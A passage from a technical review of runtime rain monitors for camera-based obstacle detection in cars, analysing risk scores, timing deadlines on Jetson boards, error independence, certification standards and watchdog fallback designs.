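The accurate monitor raises the risk by 31%. It doubles the detector's failures from 40 to 80 and gives an alarm on time for only 36% of them. The weaker monitor lowers the risk by 37%, even though it causes five times as many needless stops as the detector alone.

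Most of the added risk comes from delaying the detector. If the accurate monitor ran on another processor, so that the detector was late on only 15 obstacles, the risk would be 0.101 with the monitor still late on 60% of frames. The accurate monitor would give a lower risk than the weaker one if it were late on fewer than 41% of frames.

The ranking also depends on how severe each error is. If a missed stop were less than 1.2 times as bad as a needless stop, having no monitor would be better than using the weaker monitor.

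### The experiment on the Jetson Nano

Yuhas and Easwaran recorded 100 clips of 500 frames in one town in the CARLA simulator, then added rain to the images at ten strengths from 0 to 90%. They trained both networks on images with at most 10% rain, the level at which YOLOv7-tiny's performance began to drop, and counted images with more rain as out-of-distribution.

The design search could vary the type of monitor and each network's image size and threshold. One type of monitor scored the latent code of a β-VAE and the other the reconstruction error. On the 2 GB Jetson Nano, the monitor always ran first on the GPU so that it did not have to wait for YOLO.

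Each design required training two networks, so trying every combination would have taken too long. The search worked as follows:

1. Train both networks at the chosen image sizes and time them on the board. Yuhas and Easwaran used response times from 1,000 images.
2. Try every threshold on the stored scores, which needs no retraining, and keep the pair with the lowest risk.
3. Reject the design if its average GPU utilization exceeds the baseline's.
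4. Fit a statistical model that predicts the risk of untried designs and how uncertain each prediction is. Train the design with the largest expected improvement next.

In three-quarters of 100 repeated searches, this method found the best design within 30 rounds.

| | Detector alone, 4 Hz | Both, 3 Hz | Both, 4 Hz | Both, 5 Hz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest risk | 0.6337 | 0.2735 | 0.2104 | No feasible design |
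| Detector's image size | 192 × 192 | 384 × 384 | 160 × 160 | – |
| Detector's threshold | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.14 | – |
| Monitor's image size | – | 16 × 16 | 64 × 64 | – |
| GPU utilization | 92.5% | 66.5% | 92.3% | – |

At 4 Hz, risk fell from 0.6337 to 0.2104 with almost the same utilization. Yuhas and Easwaran report this as a 42.3% reduction, but 0.423 is the absolute difference between the two scores. The reduction relative to the baseline is 67%.

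The timing sample is large enough to detect a gap of this size. If the detector were late on 10% of 1,000 images, the standard error would be about one percentage point, or 0.03 on the risk score.

The detector that worked best with a monitor used 31% fewer pixels and a lower threshold than the one that worked best alone. Using fewer pixels left GPU time for the monitor. The β-VAE monitor beat the reconstruction monitor in every experiment because the latter missed too many deadlines. In the 2021 optical-flow study, alarms from a decoder-based monitor had been correct more often, so a developer who compared only accuracy could have chosen the worse monitor.

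A risk of 0.21 is still far too high for a real car. Needless stops make up most of it, so they occur on more than 10% of frames. At four frames per second, that means a needless decision to brake at least once every 2.4 seconds on average.

The best score the search found at 3 Hz, 0.2735, is worse than expected. A design that answers within 250 ms also answers within 333 ms, so the 4 Hz design should have scored about as well at 3 Hz. Yuhas and Easwaran call the two results on par and conclude that longer deadlines do not necessarily help. The search may have missed the better design, or retraining may have produced worse networks. They also point out that late answers can reduce false alarms, since the car discards them. If that explains the gap, a network can score better by answering late.

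Image size seems to have had little effect on GPU time. The 3 Hz design used the GPU for about 221 ms per period and the 4 Hz design for about 231 ms, although the 3 Hz detector processed nearly six times as many pixels. A large fixed overhead would explain this, and why no design fitted into the 200 ms period at 5 Hz. The lower threshold at 4 Hz may also have added GPU time by sending more boxes to non-max suppression. If overhead was the main cause, a more efficient inference engine might have made 5 Hz possible.

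### Do the two networks fail independently?

The risk calculation assumes that when both networks finish on time, their results are independent. Yuhas and Easwaran justify this by training the monitor separately from the detector, but separate training does not make errors independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that software teams working independently make correlated mistakes, which Eckhardt and Lee attributed to some inputs being hard for everyone.

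A monitor is useful only if its alarms depend on something that also makes the detector fail. Suppose it raises an alarm on a share a of frames, whatever is on the road and whatever the detector does. Then

R_with = (1 − a) R_detector + a R_always,

where R_detector is the detector's own risk when it shares the GPU, and R_always is the risk of a car that brakes on every frame. This monitor does no better than a random number generator that brakes equally often. The combined risk can never be lower than both R_detector and R_always.

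A monitor is more useful when its flags coincide with the detector's misses, as they can in rain. Suppose 10% of frames are rainy. The detector misses 5% of obstacles in dry weather and 40% in rain, and the monitor flags 1% of dry frames and 90% of rainy ones. Without the monitor, 8.5% of obstacles are missed. If the two networks' errors are independent within each kind of weather, only 4.9% of obstacles are missed by the detector in frames the monitor doesn't flag. Assuming independence across all weather and multiplying the overall averages would give 7.7%, hiding most of the monitor's benefit.

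This makes the score of 0.2104 hard to interpret. If the networks were independent and lateness added no other link between them, either the detector alone or constant braking would have to score 0.2104 or less. Constant braking would score that low if at least 79% of frames contained a vehicle or pedestrian, because Yuhas and Easwaran count every such frame as one in which the car should brake, even if the pedestrian is on the pavement. They do not report the share of these frames or the score for constant braking.

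The printed formula for missed stops has a further problem. It multiplies the probability that the detector overlooks an obstacle by

P(monitor silent) − P(monitor silent, given that the detector is late).

If the detector's lateness is independent of the monitor's answer, this difference is zero, and the calculated risk leaves out every obstacle that the detector missed while answering on time. The correct factor is the probability that the monitor is silent, given that the detector answers on time. The published code may calculate this correctly, but anyone who relies on the 0.2104 should check that it does.

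Dependence can also make the monitor less effective. In a numerical example in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), two steps that each fail 5% of the time would fail together 0.25% of the time if they were independent, but 1.67% of the time, or 6.7 times as often, with the correlation measured in that system. The braking car's two networks share one camera. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy may not help when a fault arises before the data reaches the redundant parts, and lists frozen frames among such faults. If the camera keeps delivering the same picture of an empty dry road, both networks will output "clear".

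Using a different sensor and a different kind of algorithm reduces this danger. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a learned system with a conventional obstacle detector that uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Under stated conditions, the conventional detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. That guarantee determines a maximum safe speed for the car. This method detects obstacles directly and does not need to recognise rain, but it adds a sensor and more computation.

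Developers can avoid the independence assumption by replaying recorded drives through both networks on the real board, saving each output with its response time, and counting the missed and needless stops. They should also score constant braking, and random braking at the monitor's alarm rate, since a useful monitor has to beat both.

### Failures that last for many frames

Yuhas and Easwaran also assume that results are independent from one frame to the next. They justify this by noting that both networks process each image without using earlier results, and that other researchers make the same assumption. But they concede that the assumption is unrealistic for a practical system, because rain continues from one frame to the next and the car's actions affect what the camera sees.

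The probability of an accident depends on this assumption, although the average risk per frame does not. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses 10% of frames independently, the chance of missing all 14 frames in a given run is one in 100 trillion. If each miss makes the next one 80% likely, the chance is about one in 180.

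Independence is the wrong model for detections at nearby times from most cameras. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) described such detections as highly correlated. Newer methods still assume independence, including *Black-Box Edge AI Model Selection with Conformal Latency and Accuracy Guarantees* (2025), which chooses networks under a strict deadline.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models whole hazards instead of frames. A hazard lasts for a random time, during which the car may detect it promptly, detect it late or overlook it. Accidents above 15 m/s are classed as serious and those below as minor. In one experiment, the car initially overlooks one hazard in 1,000, for an average of 0.8 seconds when driving fast between intersections. After 9,100 hours of driving,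 the probability of a serious accident is about 0.1%. If the car initially overlooks one hazard in 10,000, that probability is ten times lower.

A developer could add the monitor's response time to the period in which the car overlooks the hazard. But some inputs to the risk estimate, such as how often a late detection ends in an accident, may be impossible to measure accurately. Popov and colleagues therefore try a range of values and look for the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

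### Discarding late answers

Yuhas and Easwaran discard late answers to reduce false alarms, and say that ignoring missed deadlines is common in control systems.

Discarding late results can delay an alarm that only just misses its deadline. Suppose the monitor runs at 4 Hz, so each frame has 250 ms, and an alarm would be ready after 270 ms. If the car discards it, the next alarm may not arrive until 500 ms, and at 50 km/h the car travels another 3.2 m in the meantime. Letting the work finish would use 20 ms of the next frame's time, which could make that frame late as well. A developer should test both rules, because the best pair of networks under one may not be the best under the other.

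The simulated braking system in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava, 2026) lets late work finish. The sum of the detection delay, network delay and inference time must be less than the time left before the car must brake. The detection delay runs from when an obstacle becomes visible to the first frame in which the neural network recognises it, so a weaker neural network can be late even if it computes quickly.

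One study compared a medium-sized YOLO11 on a Jetson AGX Orin, which took 95 ms, with the largest version on a remote GPU, which took 29 ms plus a median network delay of 22 ms. The remote version detected obstacles almost 20 m earlier. At 60 mph (97 km/h), the highest speed tested, a car takes 0.75 seconds to cover 20 m, but the latencies differ by only 44 ms, so most of the gain must have come from the larger network's better detection. A remote detector still fails when its connection fails, but the result suggests that saving a few milliseconds is not worth a large loss of accuracy.

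Adding even a light load of other YOLO11 programs to the AGX Orin caused latency spikes of 100 to 150 ms.

### Simulated rain and unfamiliar streets

Yuhas and Easwaran used simulated images to save time and cover enough scenarios. They note that collecting unusual situations on real roads could be dangerous or costly. They also acknowledge that the risk score is valid only if the test images match what the car will encounter, and that success in simulation does not guarantee success on the road. The simulator's weather stayed at its default setting and software added the rain afterwards, so the images probably lack wet reflections and drops on the lens. The severities do not change with the weather, although a wet road lengthens the braking distance.

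A less obvious weakness is that the images with heavier rain came from different drives than the training images. Both networks trained on frames from the 20 clips with little or no rain, and heavier rain appeared only in the other 80. A monitor that reacted to an unfamiliar street could therefore seem to be detecting rain. Adding every strength of rain to the same new clips would separate the two effects.

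The results also depend on the mix of weather, and 80% of the full set of images had more than 10% rain. In a dry region, the monitor would have fewer detector failures to catch but would still raise false alarms on dry frames. The developer should reweight the results to match the weather and traffic where the car will drive, then choose the thresholds again.

### Later ways of weighing errors and lateness

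With severities of 3 and 1, a missed stop counts the same whether the obstacle is 5 or 50 m away. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates the braking needed to avoid a collision, given the car's reaction time. This measures errors and delays on the same scale. At 50 km/h, a car that detects an obstacle at 30 m must brake at 3.4 m/s² if it reacts after 100 ms, and at 4.5 m/s² if it reacts after 600 ms. For false detections, the paper measures how much speed the car loses.

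Another option is to report the scores separately. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) scores monitors for aircraft landing by safety gain, remaining hazard and lost availability. Adding monitors increased the safety gain but reduced availability. Separate scores show what each design gives up, but someone still has to choose one.

Better detection can also lead to worse braking. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) compared the driving decisions that resulted from running the same detector on small and large images. Across the tests, 34–62% of the larger images that changed the quality of the decision made it worse. In one case, the detector found a bus in the larger image that it had missed in the smaller one. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software estimated its position incorrectly and braked hard.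 Under the 2023 study's measure, this would have been a success because the image contained a vehicle.

On 850 driving scenes, always using the large image did not reliably reduce the braking loss. An ideal selector that used it for at most one frame in five removed 31% of the loss. That selector knows the outcome of both choices in advance, so no real system can match it. Cong and Luong also leave out the harm done by late answers, so their results don't show which design is best under a deadline.

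Weng and Yun included delay when they tested image size in closed-loop driving. Smaller images caused many more traffic-light violations but made little difference to lane keeping. Switching from small to full-size images within 5 m of a traffic light reduced red-light violations to 15, from 42 with small images throughout. The test relied on knowing where the lights were, information that a map could supply.

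For robot arms, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive a limit on false alarms that depends on how late the monitor warns of a failure. When an alarm makes the robot stop and start again, it saves the time the robot would have spent finishing an attempt that would have failed, and the acceptable false-alarm rate is proportional to the time saved. Other things being equal, a monitor that warns three-quarters of the way through a failed run is allowed only a quarter as many false alarms as one that warns at the start.

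They then compared real monitors with never intervening. The monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons using ordinary measures of detection and timing, but in none of the 15 based on the cost of finishing the task. These robots could safely carry on with a failing attempt until time ran out. More false alarms are justified in a car, which can't safely carry on towards a pedestrian.

*CODEI* (Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues, 2025) widens the choice to the whole vehicle. Its method selects sensors, detection algorithms, a motion planner and a computer together, while limiting cost, weight, power and computation. It treats an object as detectable if the rates of missed and false detections are below set limits. Those limits make the search manageable, but they don't let the method trade a little accuracy for a faster network. A developer could use such a method to choose the board, then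 measure risk on that board to choose the two networks.

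## Arguing that the deadline and the memory budget will hold

A risk score measured on one board describes that board during the test. Before a manufacturer can sell the car, an assessor has to accept that thousands of other boards will behave as well for years. The argument has five premises:

1. The deadline is right.
2. The tests cover the heaviest load that the board could credibly face.
3. The timing bound holds on every unit, at every temperature and after every software update.
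4. Memory cannot run out.
5. A missed deadline leads to a safe state.

### The deadline

In the example at 100 km/h, the monitor had 69 ms if the car braked at 5 m/s² and 687 ms if it braked at 6.43 m/s². A small error in the assumed deceleration can therefore matter more than an error in the timing measurements. A rain monitor also needs a deceleration figure that holds on wet roads.

The team can support its braking figure with tests on wet roads and worn tyres, and make the car slow down when it cannot brake that hard. The signal to slow down must come from outside the monitor, such as from a rain sensor on the windscreen. Otherwise, if the monitor fails to detect rain, the car will also be driving too fast for the monitor's deadline to leave enough braking distance.

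### The load

*Continuous verification*, by the timing-tool vendor LDRA, points out that the true worst case may occur under conditions so rare that engineers never see them in the laboratory. Testing for longer only partly solves this problem.

Enforcing limits is better than guessing how busy the road or the logger might get. The software can cap the detector at 400 boxes, the logging program at a fixed write rate and each background program at a share of CPU time. The team then tests the board with every program at its cap. Where the team can't enforce a cap, as with memory bandwidth under Green Contexts, it can run a program that uses as much bandwidth as possible during the test.

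Toolmakers disagree about such artificial loads. *Don't Do It* (Electronic Design, 2026), by an engineer at TASKING, rejects them because they cannot reproduce real contention. *Designing for Safety and Reliability in Multicore Hard-Real Time Applications* (Thomas, 2025) recommends CPU stress tests to increase confidence. An assessor should want tests with both the car's real software and artificial loads. The real software produces the access patterns that will occur on the road, and an artificial load shows how much margin remains if a later version uses more of the board.

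### Every unit, temperature and update

By the same calculation as for clean sessions, if five boards pass a timing test, up to 45% of the boards in production could still be too slow. Testing 59 randomly chosen boards without a failure lowers that limit to 5%, and testing 299 lowers it to 1%. The factory can also test every unit briefly. A one-minute test at ten frames per second gives only 600 runs, so it won't reveal rare stalls, but it can catch a badly fitted heat sink or a board in the wrong power mode.

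The team can test the effect of heat by running the full load in a climate chamber at the highest permitted temperature, with the fan blocked if the car has one. If the chip eventually slows down, the car needs to treat a high temperature as a fault and respond before the clock speed drops.

An update that changes a driver or recompiles the network can invalidate all this evidence. At start-up, the car should compare its compiled network, driver version and clock settings with a list of tested configurations, and not rely on the monitor if they differ. The manufacturer can also release each update to test cars first. If 300 cars each drive for ten hours without an overrun, the 3/N rule gives 95% confidence that the rate is below one overrun per 1,000 hours, provided the cars and their routes resemble the rest of the fleet.

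### Memory

Suppose the programs on a board normally leave 500 MB free, and one of them leaks 1 MB an hour. The free memory would run out after about three weeks of continuous running. In a one-day test, the leak would take only 24 MB, which engineers could easily mistake for normal variation.

The monitor can reserve and lock its own memory at start-up, but it also needs protection from other programs. If each program has a hard memory limit, one that leaks memory will fail before the board runs short. The limits plus the operating system's own needs must add up to less than the available memory. The limits must also cover GPU allocations, which an ordinary Linux memory limit may not count on a board with unified memory. The team can check this by making the detector request more GPU memory than its limit allows while the monitor is running.

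### The safe state

The software that should notice a missed deadline may stop when the monitor does. Engineers test for this by injecting faults. They kill the monitor's process, hang the GPU, fill the memory and disconnect the camera, and measure how long the car takes to start braking in each case.

Stopping is not always safe either. A warehouse robot can usually cut power to its motors safely, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision, and an aircraft in flight needs another controller to take over. The safety argument has to cover the fallback action as well as how long that action takes to start.

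### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation has the most detailed guidance on timing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published AMC 20-193, *Use of multi-core processors*, in 2022. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed in 2024 with AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors*, which it lists as active. The two documents have nearly identical objectives. Neither is mandatory, but in Europe, a company that uses another method has to show EASA that the method is equally safe.

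The guidance applies to chips with at least two active cores that host software at assurance level A, B or C, the three most demanding of five levels. At levels A and B, the company has to:

- identify every "interference channel", such as a shared cache, through which programs could affect each other, and verify its protection against the interference;
- show that total demand never exceeds the chip's resources, even in the worst case;
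- show that every program has enough time when all the software runs in its final configuration;
- detect failures inside the chip and contain their effects, possibly with a "safety net" that is independent of the chip.

At level C, the company does not have to check total demand or meet the objective on containing failures. It may also skip the interference analysis if the safety analysis does not call for strict partitioning, but it must then test all the software together.

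A company may measure a program's worst-case execution time (WCET) in isolation only if it has shown that other programs cannot slow that program down. One way to show this is robust partitioning, which prevents any program from taking more than its share of time, memory or other resources. None of NVIDIA's mechanisms for dividing a Jetson GPU is enough for robust partitioning, because each leaves something shared. The company would therefore have to determine the monitor's WCET by analysis and confirm it by testing with everything else running.

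The guidance assumes that programs stay on the cores where they started, but Linux on a Jetson board moves them between cores unless the developer prevents it. The guidance also exempts a GPU controlled by another core, but only if the GPU shares no memory or cache with that core. A Jetson's GPU shares memory with the CPU, so it is not exempt.

### Cars

ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of car electronics, defines "freedom from interference" to mean that a failure in one component cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement. For software on a shared processor, the 2018 edition lists possible causes of interference, including timing faults such as blocked execution, memory faults such as overwriting another program's data, and faults in the messages between programs. It also requires developers to estimate upper limits on the software's execution time and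 memory use.

This protection must keep a logging program from delaying the monitor, and keep the monitor from delaying braking software that the team developed more rigorously. As Electronic Design notes, car and industrial standards give less detailed timing guidance than the aviation documents, so a car maker could sensibly borrow aviation's list of interference channels. ISO (2024) has also published PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles with a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems.

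### Medical devices

IEC 62304, the life-cycle standard for medical software, requires manufacturers to specify performance requirements and gives timing and memory size as examples. If a software failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the acceptance criteria for each unit also cover resource allocation and memory overflows where relevant. Clause 6.3.2 is about re-releasing modified software, though Swami cites it as requiring timing to be verified under foreseeable conditions.

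Swami also writes that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "requires" manufacturers to assess robustness under foreseeable conditions of use. The document, dated January 2025, is a draft of non-binding recommendations. Such an assessment is still reasonable, since the network in the Orin Nano load test would have passed an accuracy check even though it often missed its time budget.

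Swami proposes two acceptance conditions. No class probability may move by more than 0.05 under load, and P99 latency must stay within the device's cycle time. The timing condition is too weak for a hard deadline, because a device could meet it and still be late in 1% of cycles.

Swami cites a study of 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA, of which 60 had a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the leading cause, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. These figures do not show how many recalls involved late answers.

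### Guidance on AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety-related systems, describes methods but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), and the British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the ISO/IEC (2024) edition as current. ISO/IEC is preparing a follow-up series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TS 22440), and the comment period for the draft of its third part closed in April 2026.

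According to an annex to TR 5469, several techniques in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, suit AI. They include worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis, guaranteed maximum response times, fixed resource allocation and tests of memory limits. The annex mainly concerns components that existing standards can handle, such as compiled code and libraries. A team can therefore argue about a neural monitor's timing much as it would for other software, but it needs different evidence to show that the network recognises unfamiliar rain.

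The report also classifies AI by its role. At usage level A1, AI, such as a monitor that brakes a car, can make automatic decisions in a safety-related system. At level C, AI is outside the safety function, and its failure is not critical to keeping risk acceptable. The level affects how much the team has to prove about the monitor.

### Safety-certified GPU software

NVIDIA employees state in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* that QNX is the only commercial real-time operating system that supports CUDA, and that it supports only a safety-certified subset. They add that most real-time operating systems lack drivers for cameras and for advanced displays and networking. A team that leaves Linux may therefore have to write or buy drivers as well as port its monitor.

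TR 5469 is too broad when it describes TensorRT as certified without stating any limits. According to NVIDIA's programming reference for TensorRT 10, the safety setting restricts a network to a certified subset of operations. It works only on the GPU, not the DLA, and only in NVIDIA's Drive products for cars. That certification does not cover an ordinary Jetson running Linux and standard TensorRT.

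Before training the monitor, a team should check that the certified subset includes all the monitor's layers. Changing a layer late can make detection worse, as happened when the Edge TPU could not run the VAE's activation function. The team should also check that the subset includes the CUDA features it relies on. For example, keeping the whole processing loop on the GPU requires CUDA graphs that can repeat without the CPU.

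Certification gives some confidence that the software does what its manual describes under stated conditions. It does not supply a worst-case execution time (WCET) for a customer's network running beside other programs, so the team still has to establish that bound.

### Bounding the monitor

One strategy is to prove that the monitor's response time never exceeds the deadline, but *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* points out that a scheduling algorithm does not control interference between cores. On a Jetson, most of the evidence has to come from measurement.

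Measurement alone cannot show that a failure rate is very low. To show fewer than one dangerous overrun in ten million hours, the team would need 30 million hours without an overrun by the 3/N rule, or about 3,400 years on one board. Even a perfect timing bound would not cover a crashed process or a GPU fault, so the car would still need a way to respond when the monitor gives no answer.

### A watchdog and a fallback

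The other strategy is to assume the monitor will sometimes be late and add a watchdog, a small program on a separate processor that triggers a fallback when the monitor's outputs stop. Only the watchdog and the fallback then need a proven time bound, and both can be short enough for static analysis.

In a simple design, the watchdog records when the camera captured the newest frame that the monitor has finished processing. It checks the age of that frame every P milliseconds. If the age exceeds a limit A, the watchdog commands the brakes within C milliseconds.

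Suppose a hazard appears just after the camera captures a frame, and the monitor fails after answering it. The brake command comes at most A + P + C after the hazard. The limit A cannot be too short, or the watchdog would brake during normal operation. If the camera captures a frame every T milliseconds and the monitor answers within R, the newest answered frame can be T + R old just before the next answer arrives. The design therefore works if

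T + R + P + C ≤ G,

where G is the time available between the hazard becoming visible and the brake command.

In the earlier example, G is 102 ms with braking at 5 m/s². At 30 frames per second, a watchdog that checks every 10 ms and needs 1 ms to act leaves 58 ms for the monitor, compared with 69 ms without a watchdog. With braking at 6.43 m/s², G is 720 ms. A monitor that runs ten times a second and returns each result within 80 ms could then fail to return a result five times in a row before the watchdog had to brake. This tolerance would avoid many needless stops.

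If a separate thread reports that the monitor is alive, the reports may continue after inference has stopped. The watchdog should therefore accept only a finished answer with its frame number as a sign that the monitor is alive. If the watchdog also triggers the camera, it can time each capture without relying on the Jetson's clock.

Orin's safety island could run the watchdog, but it is on the same chip as the GPU and may fail with it. A separate microcontroller with its own clock and power supply is closer to the independent safety net in the FAA guidance.

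| Failure | Bounding the monitor | Watchdog and fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late answer | Does not occur if the bound holds | Car brakes within a proved time |
| Crash or hung GPU | No protection | Car brakes within a proved time |
| Wrong "clear" that arrives on time | No protection | No protection |
| Monitor delays the object detector | Protection if the analysis includes the detector | No protection unless the watchdog also checks the detector |
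| Needless stops caused by lateness | Do not occur if the bound holds | As frequent as the fallbacks |

A watchdog can occasionally send the monitor a stored image of heavy rain and check that it raises an alarm. At ten frames per second, one test every ten seconds uses 1% of the frames. The test would catch a monitor that always outputs "clear", but not one that misses an unfamiliar kind of rain.

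Treating the monitor as untrusted also limits what the team may claim for it. If its failure is not critical, as at level C, the car must already be acceptably safe without it, so the team cannot use the monitor's alarms to justify an object detector that misses too many pedestrians in the rain. To claim that benefit, the team must show that the monitor detects those conditions and is available when they occur.

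Most teams on a Jetson should combine a watchdog with timing tests. The watchdog triggers a stop when an answer is late, so the tests only have to show that such stops are rare.

A neural network can meet its deadline and still give a wrong answer, so it also needs a different safeguard, such as the conventional LiDAR detector in Synergistic Simplex. TR 5469 includes a similar option, in which conventional software keeps an AI system's output within safe limits, but warns that simple limits can be so tight that the AI adds nothing. For example, a car limited to walking pace would rarely need a rain monitor.
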